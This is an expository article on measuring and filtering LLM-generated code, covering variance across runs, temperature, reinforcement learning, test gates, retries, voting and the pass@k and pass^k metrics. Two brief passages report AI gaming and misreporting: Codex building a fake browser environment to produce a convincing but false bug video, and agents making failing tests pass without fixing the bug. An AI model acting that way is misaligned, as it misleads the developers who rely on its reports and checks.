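After two runs, caveman mode appeared to save 69% of the cost, in line with the advertising, but after 50 runs the saving was 26%. A single expensive run explains the difference. The second standard run must have cost about $58 to raise the two-run average to $40.38.

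The apparent improvement in the code is even less certain. Luu gives the standard deviation between runs as 0.075, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.075 × √2, or about 0.11. That is about five times the 0.02 difference between the 50-run averages. Even with 50 runs per setup, the standard error of the difference is 0.075 × √(2/50) = 0.015, so the 0.02 advantage in speedup is only slightly larger than that error.

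On two further tasks, caveman mode probably produced worse results. Luu estimated the probability that it produces better results at 0.96 on the first task, 0.17 on a second code-speeding task and 0.04 on a program that plays the card game Lost Cities. It very probably saved money on the first two tasks, but the evidence was weaker on the third (0.79). He calls these quick benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 wrote the script for the statistics, so the exact probabilities should be treated with some caution. Still, fifty runs on one task could not have shown how caveman mode performs on another. Luu tried more models and settings, found no consistent pattern and decided that the add-on wasn't worth using.

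### When a change to the setup pays

A change that works can still cost more than it saves. Suppose a new rule takes 120 minutes to write and test. It reduces the failure rate from 5% to 1%, and each failure costs 20 minutes to repair. The rule saves 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 minutes per run on average, so it breaks even after 120 / 0.8 = 150 runs. In general, the break-even number is

N = C / ((q₀ − q₁) × L)

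where C is the cost of the change, q₀ and q₁ are the failure rates before and after it, and L is the cost of one failure.

For a one-off task, the developer should edit the output rather than write a rule, because even if the run fails, the repair takes 20 minutes and writing a rule takes two hours. A team that gives its agents 30 similar tasks a day recovers those two hours in five days.

Small side effects can greatly increase the number of runs needed to break even. If the rule adds 30 seconds to every run, the saving drops from 0.8 to 0.3 minutes and the break-even point moves to 400 runs. If it also causes new failures in 0.5% of runs, the saving drops to 0.2 minutes and the break-even point moves to 600 runs. The rule breaks even sooner when failures are more severe. If a failure wastes 400 hours, as with program E, the same four-point reduction saves an average of 16 hours per run,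 and the rule breaks even immediately. These calculations assume that the developer knows both failure rates, but measuring them takes far more runs than most teams perform.

### Temperature and the efficiency of correct programs

A low temperature favours the most likely programs, which aren't always the best ones. Rajput and colleagues found that a moderate increase in temperature raised pass@1 for nearly all the models they tested, while the programs that passed varied more in how they ran. They requested five Python programs per problem and focused on cases where all five were correct. They then recorded how often each program executed each of Python's basic instructions and measured how much these profiles differed.

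The date task shows why efficiency becomes less stable as temperature rises. Programs A, B and C all return correct answers, but C is slow. C's share of their combined probability rises from about 2% at temperature 0.5 to 11% at temperature 1 and 23% at temperature 2. Tests that check only the answers accept all three programs, so users experience the change as occasional slowness.

The instruction profiles are only a rough measure of efficiency because Rajput and colleagues converted the instruction counts into proportions. Two programs that execute the same mix of instructions look identical even if one runs a thousand times longer. Average differences in run-time profile were small, about 1% of the theoretical maximum, with outliers of 10% to 15%. The finding is better evidence of varying behaviour than of a specific slowdown.

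Other experiments contradict the claim about correctness. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 128 samples per problem on the HumanEval programming benchmark, and all seven models they tested scored lower at temperature 1 than with greedy decoding. GPT-4-Turbo fell from 89.6% to 84.1%, and Llama-3-8B from 58.5% to 31.8%. In the unconstrained runs by Biagiola and colleagues, CodeLlama-34B fell from 50.3% at temperature 0.1 to 40.8% at temperature 1, while Gemma-2-9B barely changed.

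Both patterns can occur because a higher temperature helps on tasks where the most likely program is wrong and hurts on tasks where it is right. Which effect is larger depends on the model, the tasks and how much the temperature increases. All of these models are now old, so a developer has to measure the effect on the current system.

### How training reshapes the distribution

Training changes the model's parameters and can therefore alter its output for every prompt. In reinforcement learning for code, software samples several programs per task, runs tests on them and adjusts the model to make programs with above-average rewards more probable. In a simplified model with a separate adjustable score for each whole program, one small training step changes the score of program y in proportion to

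P(y) × (R(y) − R̄)

where P(y) is the program's current probability, R(y) its reward and R̄ the average reward.

Suppose programs A, B and C pass the tests and earn 1, while D and E earn 0. The average reward is 0.92, and the adjustments are 0.035 for A, 0.030 for B, 0.008 for C, −0.055 for D and −0.018 for E. The wrong programs become rarer, as intended. But A's lead over B and C also grows, although all three earned the same reward, because A was more probable to begin with.

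Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, call the extreme form of this narrowing entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads, and it falls when training rewards outputs the model is already likely to produce. They argue that training on the average reward can raise pass@1 without improving pass@k much, where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds, averaged over tasks.

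Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@8, as a hypothetical pair of tasks shows. Before training, the model solves one task with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.1. Afterwards, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0. Pass@1 rises from 0.30 to 0.45, but pass@8 falls from 0.78 to 0.50 because the model can no longer solve the second task, however many times it tries.

The evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. Song and colleagues found that preference training, which teaches a model from comparisons between answers, reduced the spread of scores between samples on HumanEval and several other benchmarks. By contrast, *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports that an initial round of training on examples followed by reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 31.9% to 43.0% and pass@8 from 46.7% to 60.7% on 270 problem reports held out of training. When the reinforcement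 learning after that initial round rewarded only correctness, pass@8 still rose from 51.1% to 56.7%.

So narrowing isn't inevitable, at least up to eight attempts. But a rise in pass@8 doesn't prove that variety survived, because a model that writes the same correct program every time also has a perfect pass@8. Testing for variety would require comparing the solutions themselves.

The choice of reward influences which programs survive training. *Beyond pass@k* (2026) explains that the standard reward credits each correct program in a group of samples separately, so ten copies of program A earn ten times as much as one. An alternative gives the whole group a reward of 1 if any member is correct, so further copies add nothing. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) examines a reward based on the share of tests passed, and finds that this share is an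 unreliable sign of progress toward a fully correct program. For example, if one test in 100 uses 29 February, program D earns 0.99 despite breaking a clear requirement.

### Training on the worst results

Risk-averse training maximizes the average reward over the worst share of responses, such as the worst 5%, rather than over all responses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out this objective, known as conditional value at risk or expected shortfall. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an early test that trained the small models GPT-2 and GPT-J to produce less negative and toxic text.

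Ren and colleagues report that RiskPO, a risk-averse training method, beat a standard method based on average reward in mathematics and code generation, on both pass@1 and pass@k. Since a single problem gives a reward of only 0 or 1, they group several problems into a bundle and add up the scores. Training then puts extra weight on the lowest-scoring bundles and ignores the highest.

The tail in that experiment consists of hard problems that the model fails to solve, not programs that cause unusual harm. A function with a security hole and one that rejects 29 February would both score 0, so the objective penalizes them equally. Training against harm would need a reward that reflects severity, for example a loss of 400 for program E and 8 for D.

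This training would also need many runs. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that a simple method for training on the worst α% of outputs discards all the others, which at 1% is 99 of every 100 runs. Each run can be long, as Lopopolo mentions single Codex runs of more than six hours. Even successful training remains a soft constraint, because it lowers the probability of program E without ruling it out.

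## Testing, filtering and choosing among generated programs

Most teams test each program a generator writes, discard the failures, and often generate several programs so that they can keep one. The programs that reach users therefore follow a different distribution from the programs the generator writes.

### What a gate does to the distribution

A gate is an automatic check, such as a test suite, that accepts or rejects a generated program. Suppose the booking website's gate has a time limit and a test for 29 February, but no test for hidden commands. It rejects the slow program C and the buggy program D, and accepts A, B and E, which together have probability 0.84. Dividing each accepted program's probability by 0.84 gives the distribution after filtering: 0.524 for A, 0.452 for B and 0.024 for E. The gate removes eight-ninths of the bad programs, measured by probability, but an accepted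 program is slightly more likely to have the security hole than an untested one, because E's original probability of 0.02 is now divided by a total smaller than 1.

Two numbers describe how well a gate works on a task: s, the share of correct programs it accepts, and f, its false-pass rate, the share of wrong programs it accepts. A new program is correct and accepted with probability ps, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is therefore

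(1 − p)f / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Consider the effect of task difficulty on a gate that accepts 98% of correct programs (s = 0.98) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). On an easy task, where 90% of generated programs are correct (p = 0.90), the gate accepts 8,820 of the 9,000 correct programs in a sample of 10,000, and 50 of the 1,000 wrong ones. Of the 8,870 accepted programs, 50 are wrong, or 0.56%. On a hard task with p = 0.02, the gate accepts 196 of 200 correct programs and 490 of 9,800 wrong ones, so about 71% of the accepted programs are wrong.

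Passing the gate multiplies the odds that a program is correct by s/f, here 19.6 for both tasks. The odds rise from 9:1 to about 176:1 on the easy task, but only from 1:49 to 2:5 on the hard one.

Most of the improvement has to come from lowering f. On the hard task, 71% of accepted programs would still be wrong even if the gate accepted every correct one, but cutting f to 0.005 would reduce that share to 20%. Rejecting correct programs mainly wastes runs, though it can waste many. In *Scattered Forest Search* (2024), tests that GPT-3.5 wrote for itself misclassified about a third of solutions, with a false-negative rate of 27.5%.

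### Retrying until a program passes

A common harness rule is to generate programs until one passes the tests. Let a = ps + (1 − p)f be the chance that the gate accepts a single program. With at most N tries, the chance of ending up with a correct program is

(ps / a) × (1 − (1 − a)ᴺ)

Iyengar (2026) proves this formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* and shows that it also covers a harness that generates all N programs first and picks one at random from those that pass. Increasing N raises only the second factor, the chance that at least one program passes. The first factor, the share of accepted programs that are correct, doesn't depend on N, and the chance of success can't exceed it.

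The next table applies the formula to the same gate, with s = 0.98 and f = 0.05.

| Task success probability p | Accepted programs that are wrong | Tasks with an accepted program within ten tries | Tasks that end with a wrong accepted program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.56% | almost 100% | 0.56% |
| 0.50 | 4.9% | 99.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.10 | 31% | 79% | 25% |
| 0.02 | 71% | 51% | 36% |

About half of the tasks with p = 0.02 yield an accepted program within ten tries, and most of those programs are wrong. The developer sees only a passing test suite, which does not show whether the task was easy or hard.

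Suppose a team has 90 tasks with p = 0.90 and ten with p = 0.02. With one try per task, it gets on average 79.6 correct programs and 0.9 wrong ones that passed. With up to ten tries, it gets 90.9 correct and 4.1 wrong, and the ten hard tasks supply 88% of the wrong ones. The second try adds 9.2 correct programs and 0.5 wrong ones, while the remaining eight add only 2.2 correct and 2.7 wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the team should stop after three tries. A program that passed on the eighth try almost certainly belongs to a hard task, so a late pass is a sign that the program may be wrong.

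Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this trade-off on HumanEval with models that are now old. They generated 200 programs per task, filtered them with the benchmark's ordinary tests, and used a much larger test set to find wrong programs that had passed. Each correct program earned 1 point, and they varied the penalty for a wrong one from 0 to 8. Even when computation was free, the best number of tries was often below ten. For weak models with high penalties for errors, it could be zero, so a team would do better not to use the generator. Some weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o however often they retried.

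The false-pass rate f depends on the kind of wrong programs the generator writes as well as on the tests. Iyengar found that it rises with model capability on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests. A plausible reason is that a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right. A team that measures f with one model may therefore underestimate it after upgrading to a stronger one, although the higher p can still reduce the total number of errors.

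The formula assumes independent attempts, but coding agents usually read the failure report and edit the same program. This should raise the chance of a correct result. It can also raise f, because the agent can use the report to make the failing test pass without fixing the underlying bug.

### Choosing the best of n

Best-of-n selection generates n programs, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The score might be the number of tests passed, a speed measurement or a rating from a language model. Iyengar shows that as n grows, the chance of keeping a correct program approaches the share of correct programs among those with the very highest scores. Best-of-n selection can therefore work poorly even when the score is accurate on average.

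Suppose the website's developer generates 50 date functions and keeps the shortest one that passes, and that E is slightly shorter than B. About 64% of such sets contain E at least once, so E's share rises from 2% of the raw output to 64% of the selected output. Selecting the program with the best score also favors programs whose scores overstate their quality.

Teams usually rely on rules of thumb, such as always using the strongest model, to decide how many programs to generate and how many checks to run on each. Iyengar instead estimates p, s and f from a small pilot of programs already known to be correct or incorrect, then calculates which plan should succeed most often. On seven benchmarks, including code and software agents, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points on at least one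 benchmark. The pilot takes the most work because someone has to know which programs are correct.

### Voting by behaviour and declining to answer

When no tests with known answers exist, a harness can compare the programs with one another. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, do this as follows:

1. A language model writes many programs for the task.
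2. A model also writes test inputs, without the expected outputs.
3. Software groups the programs by execution signature, the list of outputs that each one gives on those inputs.
4. If the largest group contains at least a chosen share of the programs, the software returns any member of it. Otherwise it abstains, which means that it returns nothing.

The method relies on correct programs behaving alike while wrong ones fail in different ways. For each task, Ravuri and Amarasinghe drew 50 programs from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest-style problems, about 65% of the individual programs were wrong. When the method required a minimum number of matching programs before returning an answer, it answered 36.8% of the tasks, with a reported error rate of 2% among those answers. With a higher minimum, it answered only 15.6% of the tasks, with no observed errors.

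Abstention produces much of that improvement. Always returning a program from the largest group, with no threshold, solved 51% of the tasks, compared with 35% for an average single program. The 2% setting solved about as many tasks as an average program, but for most of the remaining tasks it returned nothing instead of a wrong answer. Abstaining has little value unless a person can take over the unanswered tasks.

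The error rate could exceed 2% on new tasks, because Ravuri and Amarasinghe chose the thresholds to meet their error targets on the same tasks that they report. The targets also seem to be shares of all 212 tasks rather than of the answers given. Relaxing the target from 0% to 1% raised the number of solved tasks from 33 to 54, but one wrong answer alongside 54 correct ones would be an error rate of 1.8%. If the targets are shares of all tasks, up to four of roughly 80 answers were wrong at the 2% setting, or about 5%, which is still far below 65%.

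Functional clustering also needs each input to have exactly one correct output. Ravuri and Amarasinghe exclude problems that accept several answers, such as any ordering of a list, because two correct programs could then land in different groups. Programs that differ in important ways can also land in the same group, as in the date example. If the inputs are all real dates written like 2026-03-09, including at least one 29 February, and there's no strict time limit, programs A, B, C and E all fall into one group with probability 0.94. Returning any member of that group gives the website program E about 2% of the time, so the vote doesn't protect against the security hole.

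Voting fails when the correct behaviour is rare and the model prefers a particular wrong one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) took 10,000 samples for each of a set of mathematics problems and found many where correct answers appeared too rarely to win a vote. Iyengar reports that, for an old 8-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark, majority voting stayed near 43% although 98% of problems had at least one correct sample. A gate with a low false-pass rate could have found many of those correct answers, since it checks each sample separately.

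### Measuring disagreement without a reference solution

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, use disagreement to estimate how unreliable the generator is on a task. They define incoherence as the probability that two freshly generated programs give different outputs on a randomly chosen input. If two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The chance of disagreement therefore can't exceed the chance that the first is wrong plus the chance that the second is wrong:

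incoherence ≤ 2 × error

An incoherence of 0.20 implies that a new program is wrong on at least 10% of inputs, and calculating this bound doesn't require a reference solution.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. They generated ten programs per task and ran them on 1,000 inputs made by fuzzing, which means randomly altering existing inputs. Programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks that had at least one observed error. The abstract describes this as identifying two-thirds of incorrect programs, but the percentages count tasks, and disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong.

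When the programs agreed on every comparison, the average error was 19% on MBPP, compared with 30% over all tasks, and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 11%. With GPT-4o, two programs per task detected 33% to 40% of the errors, and 50 programs detected about 82%, though generating 50 costs five times as much as generating ten. The method would detect no errors if the setup always returned the same program, and its detection rate on MBPP rose from 54% at a temperature of 0.2 to 81% at 1.0.

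In theory, the measure avoids all false alarms, but only if the task has one correct output for each input. Programs A and B disagree on the ambiguous text 2026-3-9, so incoherence would indicate an error, arguably a useful false alarm because the fault is in the task description.

### Errors that every run makes

Program D, which appears in 6% of runs, wrongly rejects the input 29 February, while every other program accepts it. Two newly generated programs therefore disagree on this input with probability 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or about 11%. If a second generator wrote D in 94% of runs, two of its programs would disagree with the same probability, although its error rate on this input would be 94% instead of 6%. A majority vote would choose the right behaviour for the first generator and the wrong behaviour for the second. If a generator wrote D in every run, its programs would never disagree,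 and all of them would be wrong on this input.

Comparing programs with one another can't separate these cases. That requires outside information about what the function should do, from a test with a known answer, a specification, or a user's complaint. More samples only give a more reliable estimate of what the generator usually does. Ravuri and Amarasinghe prove that the risk of mistaking a small group for a large one shrinks exponentially with the number of programs, but their proof doesn't show that the programs in the large group are correct.

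The remaining errors fit this explanation. On four HumanEval tasks, a large group of programs agreed with each other but were wrong, and in all four cases they implemented a wrong interpretation of the task. After the researchers added one clarifying sentence to each description, the largest group was correct every time.

Using several different models may not solve the problem. Engineers tried the same idea with human programmers in N-version programming, where separate teams write the same program and the system uses the majority output. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes the classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which independently written versions often failed on the same inputs, partly because the programmers had interpreted an ambiguous specification in the same way.

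Coding agents seem to show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language, and reports that failures concentrated in a few families of bugs that recurred across supposedly different versions. Weaknesses in the specification explained most of them. Voting among three versions still improved reliability on average.

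Shared failures reduce the benefit of majority voting. Suppose each of three versions fails on 10% of tasks, and the vote fails when at least two of them do. If the failures are independent, the vote fails on 2.8% of tasks. If all three share a misreading on 5% of tasks and their other failures are independent, the vote fails on about 5.8%. Adding more versions would bring the vote's failure rate closer to 5% but never below it.

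Language models that judge programs or answers share errors too. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote among judges can then increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the long run, this happens when voting raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. For example, if voting raises the acceptance rate from 0.80 to 0.88 for correct answers and from 0.30 to 0.36 for wrong ones, the first rate grows by 10% and the second by 20%. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

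### Randomised testing

Randomised testing generates new inputs instead of reusing the same ones, as a fixed test suite does. It requires a way to recognise a wrong result without a handwritten answer for each input. For the date function, the test software could write a real date as text, pass it to the function and check that the same date comes back. Testing every day in a four-year cycle takes only 1,461 tests and is certain to expose program D, even if many runs produced the same bug. It won't expose program E, because real dates never contain commands. Finding E requires inputs with quotation marks, semicolons and other characters that have special meanings on a command line.

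In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu recommends this kind of testing for agent-written code. He draws on his years at the chip designer Centaur, where about 1,000 machines tested the work of about 20 designers, and 80% of those machines were generating and running new tests. The company reviewed code only when somebody asked for it, and Luu says it shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. It also employed as many test engineers as designers, so its record doesn't show how much the random inputs contributed. Still, he is right that running a thousand different tests is more likely to find a new bug than running one test a thousand times.

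Language models make this testing easier to set up, but according to Luu they choose inputs poorly. A fuzzer written by a model usually finds real bugs within minutes, yet it misses basic cases that a person in a hurry would include, and it combines risky conditions badly unless the user gives the model detailed direction. This is another source of shared errors, since a model that misses a case when writing the program may miss it again when writing the test.

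False alarms are the other main problem. Luu found that they dropped substantially when independent agents repeatedly checked each alleged bug, and that assigning the agents different perspectives worked better than asking the same question again. Evidence from an agent also needs checking. Codex once gave him a convincing video of a bug appearing after a particular code change, but it had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result. To address gaps in the tests themselves, Luu relies partly on customer support tickets, which come from outside the loop. Agents turn the tickets into proposed fixes and try to extend the tests to catch the same bug if it recurs.

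### How good the generator needs to be

A generator doesn't have to be right very often if the checks on its programs are strong enough. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument. Its system has to find a hidden rule, such as whether a 100-digit number is prime, from 200 labelled examples. A language model sees 100 of the examples and writes up to five programs. Software runs those programs on the other 100 examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors. When the model was GPT-5 with access to tools, the selected programs scored 100% on new data for 10 of 13 rules.

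The supporting theorem has two parts. Let q be the probability that a new program has an error rate of at most ε, and let δ be the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The number of programs k must be at least

ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − q)

The selected program's error rate is then at most

ε + 2√(ln(4k/δ) / (2m))

where m is the number of held-out examples. For q = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the generator has to write 183 programs. So a 2% chance of a good program is workable, and the generator's quality affects mostly the cost. But q can't be zero. When Singhal and colleagues ran GPT-5 without tools, the same selection procedure scored close to 50%, or pure guessing, on most of the rules, because the model rarely proposed a good program in the first place.

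The second part is much more demanding. With 183 programs and 100 held-out examples, the theorem allows an error rate 44 percentage points above ε, which guarantees almost nothing. With 10,000 examples, the allowance is still 4.4 points. This bound is pessimistic, and a tighter one applies to a program that passes every check. If any of the 183 programs passes all 10,000 random checks, its error rate is below about 0.08% with 95% confidence. But program D fails on only one day in 1,461, or 0.07% of dates, so a program with the same bug could still meet that guarantee.

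The accepted-error formula leads to the same conclusion. To keep wrong programs below 1% of those accepted, a gate with s = 0.98 can have a false-pass rate of up to 8.9% when p is 0.90. When p is 0.02, it can accept only about one wrong program in 5,000. Ordinary test suites rarely come close to being that strict, but some checks are. A proof checker, for example, accepts only valid proofs, so retrying until one passes takes more computation but doesn't let wrong programs through, provided the theorem states what the user wanted.

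The theorem also requires held-out examples that the generator hasn't seen and that resemble the inputs the program will receive in use. An agent violates the first condition if it reads the test results and revises its code. The second condition fails on a public website, because an attacker chooses inputs that no sample of ordinary dates contains. Program E makes no errors on ordinary dates, so it would pass any number of checks that use them.

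## Measures of average, best-case and worst-case performance

An output distribution is too large to report in full, so evaluators reduce it to a few numbers. Pass@1 measures average performance, pass@k measures the best of k runs, and pass^k measures the chance that all k runs succeed. These measures give every failure the same weight, whether it takes a minute or a month to fix. To account for the severity of failures, evaluators need measures of loss, such as the mean loss, a high percentile or the expected shortfall.

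### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

If one run solves a task with probability p, then k independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ and all succeed with probability pᵏ. Averaging over tasks gives

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = average of pᵏ

With k = 1, both formulas give the average of p, which is pass@1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. For the date function, where p = 0.82, pass@5 is 99.98% and pass^5 is 37%.

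*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made pass@k a standard measure, although Kulal and colleagues had used it in 2019. Chen's team tested an early OpenAI model, also called Codex, on the 164 short Python tasks of HumanEval. The model solved 28.8% of the tasks with one program per task and 70.2% with 100. On one example task, each program had a 0.5% chance of being correct, so 100 programs had about a 39% chance of including at least one correct program.

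A user who generates 100 programs still has to find a correct one. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k programs. For a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions, they compared this oracle with choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token, which requires no tests. Generating one program per task solved 37.7% of the tasks. With 100 programs per task, choosing by log-probability solved 44.5% and the oracle solved 77.5%, so most of the benefit of generating 100 programs was lost without the tests.

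They also found that the best temperature depends on k. For one small model it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature produces more varied programs, which makes it more likely that at least one of the 100 works. Since temperature changes the output distribution, pass@1 and pass@100 scores that are each measured at their best temperature describe two different generators.

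Pass^k comes from customer service, where many customers make the same request and each needs a correct result. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on shop and airline requests from a customer played by a language model. Software compares the final database with the only correct one and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks in an average run, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

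GPT-4o's pass^8 of 25% is much higher than it would be if all the tasks were equally hard. If the model had a 61% chance of solving each task, its pass^8 would be 0.61⁸, or about 2%. It must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

### Estimates from a limited number of runs

Evaluators don't know p, so they run each task m times and count the successes, c. Substituting c/m for p in the formulas gives biased estimates. Suppose p is 0.5 and an evaluator estimates pass@2, whose true value is 0.75, from two runs. The runs contain zero, one or two successes with probabilities 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, and the corresponding estimates are 0, 0.75 and 1. The average estimate is 0.625, which is too low. For pass^2, the same substitution gives an average estimate of 0.375, although the true value is 0.25.

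The unbiased estimators look at every possible group of k runs among the m runs:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is 0 if b is larger than a. The first formula gives the share of groups with at least one success, and the second gives the share with only successes. Evaluators then average each result over the tasks.

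For example, if a task has 7 successes in 10 runs and k is 3, there are 120 possible groups of three runs. One group contains only failures and 35 contain only successes, so the estimates are 119/120 = 0.992 for pass@3 and 35/120 = 0.292 for pass^3. The shortcut gives 0.973 and 0.343.

Neither estimator works if k is larger than m, and even an unbiased estimate can be far from the true value when m is small. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per task to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. Generating that many takes little compute for short functions but a great deal for agents that work for hours.

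### Two generators with the same average

Suppose generator A solves each of 100 tasks with probability 0.9, while generator B always solves 90 of the tasks and never solves the other ten.

| Measure | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pass@10 | almost 1 | 0.90 |
| Pass^10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Success probability on the worst task | 0.90 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the score for one pass through the tasks | 3 points | 0 |

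A team that looks only at pass@1 would consider A and B equally good. B is more consistent across runs, and after one run of each task the team knows which ten tasks to give to a person. A does better on its worst task than B does on its own, and a second attempt will usually fix A's failures if somebody notices them. Worst-case performance therefore favours B if it is measured over repeated runs and A if it is measured over tasks.

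Comparing pass@k with pass^k shows which of the two generators a real one resembles. If every task has a success probability of 0 or 1, as with B, the two measures are equal for every k. If the same task sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, the gap between them widens as k increases.

### Results for coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated all three measures from their ten runs on each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The table gives results for two of their combinations at the recommended temperatures. The last row is pass@5 minus pass^5, which is the share of tasks solved in some but not all of five runs.

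| Measure | DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym | Devstral-2 on nano-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| Pass@5 | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| Pass^5 | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| Mixed results in five runs | 37.4% | 27.1% |

DeepSWE-preview falls between the two invented generators. If it solved every task with probability 0.344, like a weaker version of A, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. If it behaved like B, both would be 34.4%.

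Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound and pass^k a pessimistic one, but neither is a limit on the benchmark score. Over ten runs of the benchmark, DeepSWE-preview's score on R2E-Gym stayed between 31.6% and 37.0%, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over 500 tasks. The pass^5 score of 15.5% matters to someone who needs the same task to succeed five times in a row.

The largest gain from five attempts was 24.9 percentage points, from 35.4% to 60.3%, for Devstral-2 on R2E-Gym at temperature 0. The paper's introduction presents this number as the gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but it is the gap between pass@1 and pass@5. Devstral-2 scored 63.8% with a single attempt on nano-agent, so in this case a better harness raised the score more than four extra attempts with perfect selection among them.

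### Perfect Stability Rate

Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for single-prompt generation in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*. They ran 16 models on the 100 newest free problems from LeetCode, a website for programming exercises, five times per problem with each of two prompts. Their Perfect Stability Rate, the share of problems on which all five programs pass, is the same as pass^5 estimated from five runs.

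On average, the models solved 90.6% of the easy problems, 62.2% of the medium ones and 34.0% of the hard ones. The average pass rate exceeded the Perfect Stability Rate in every configuration, by 2.4 to 17.8 percentage points. These are four of the results with the longer prompt:

| Model | Average pass rate | Perfect Stability Rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.2% | 75.0% | 11.2 |
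| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 36.0% | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.8% | 43.0% | 9.8 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.4% | 32.0% | 2.4 |

Qwen-Turbo has the smallest gap because it solves each problem either nearly always or nearly never, like a weaker generator B. The gap tends to be largest for models with middling pass rates, since they have more problems that they solve in some runs but not others. But the pass rate alone doesn't determine the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a slightly higher average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the number of problems it solves in all five runs is lower by seven.

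Zhou and colleagues emphasize a different reversal, in which GPT-4.1 has a higher average pass rate than GPT-4.1-mini (59.6% to 58.4%) but lower stability (47.5% to 50.0%). This is weak evidence, because with the shorter prompt the two models tie on pass rate and GPT-4.1 is more stable. The reported 47.5% also can't be right as it stands, because a share of 100 problems has to be a whole percentage. The reversal between Gemini and Claude is larger, but it too occurs with only one of the two prompts.

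The Perfect Stability Rate is so strict that it treats a problem solved in four of five runs the same as one solved in none. An occasional retry is enough to handle the first problem, while the second requires a better generator.

### The objection to pass@k

Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* that evaluators can make almost any generator look good by choosing a large enough k. His example is a 20-sided die that passes on one face. It works only 5% of the time but has a pass@100 of 99.4%. He argues that people don't consider an agent successful if it works once in ten tries, and that they also want whole sequences of steps to work. He therefore considers pass^k a much better measure.

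The pass^k metric measures repeated success on one task, whereas the steps of a real job are different tasks. Generator B has a pass^10 of 0.90, but it would complete a job made of ten different tasks, picked at random from its hundred, only about 33% of the time. Generator A would complete such a job about 35% of the time, so the two are almost equally bad at jobs with different steps.

Pass^k depends on k as strongly as pass@k does. A generator with p = 0.99 on every task has a pass^100 of 37% and a pass^1000 of about 0.004%. Either measure is informative when k matches a number from actual use, such as the number of retries a harness allows or the number of customers who make the same request.

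Pass@k measures how a real product would perform when a reliable checker tests each program and nobody has to look at the rejected ones. Yao and colleagues likewise connect pass@k with tasks that have good verification, such as code with unit tests. Brooker accepts this exception for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no person in the loop. With a perfect checker, the die would take 20 rolls on average to produce a correct result, and pass@100 would be the success rate of a harness that rolls up to 100 times.

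With an imperfect checker, pass@k can greatly overstate how often users receive a correct program. Take a generator with p = 0.05 and the gate from the earlier examples, which accepts 98% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones. A harness that makes up to 100 attempts and keeps the first accepted program delivers a correct one about 51% of the time, although pass@100 is 99.4%.

A test that checks only the final result isn't enough for agents that act on live systems. If an agent sends a customer the wrong refund on its first attempt and the right one on its second, pass@2 counts the task as solved. So Brooker is right about many uses of agents, but his title is too harsh for code that a harness can generate in a sandbox, test thoroughly and throw away.

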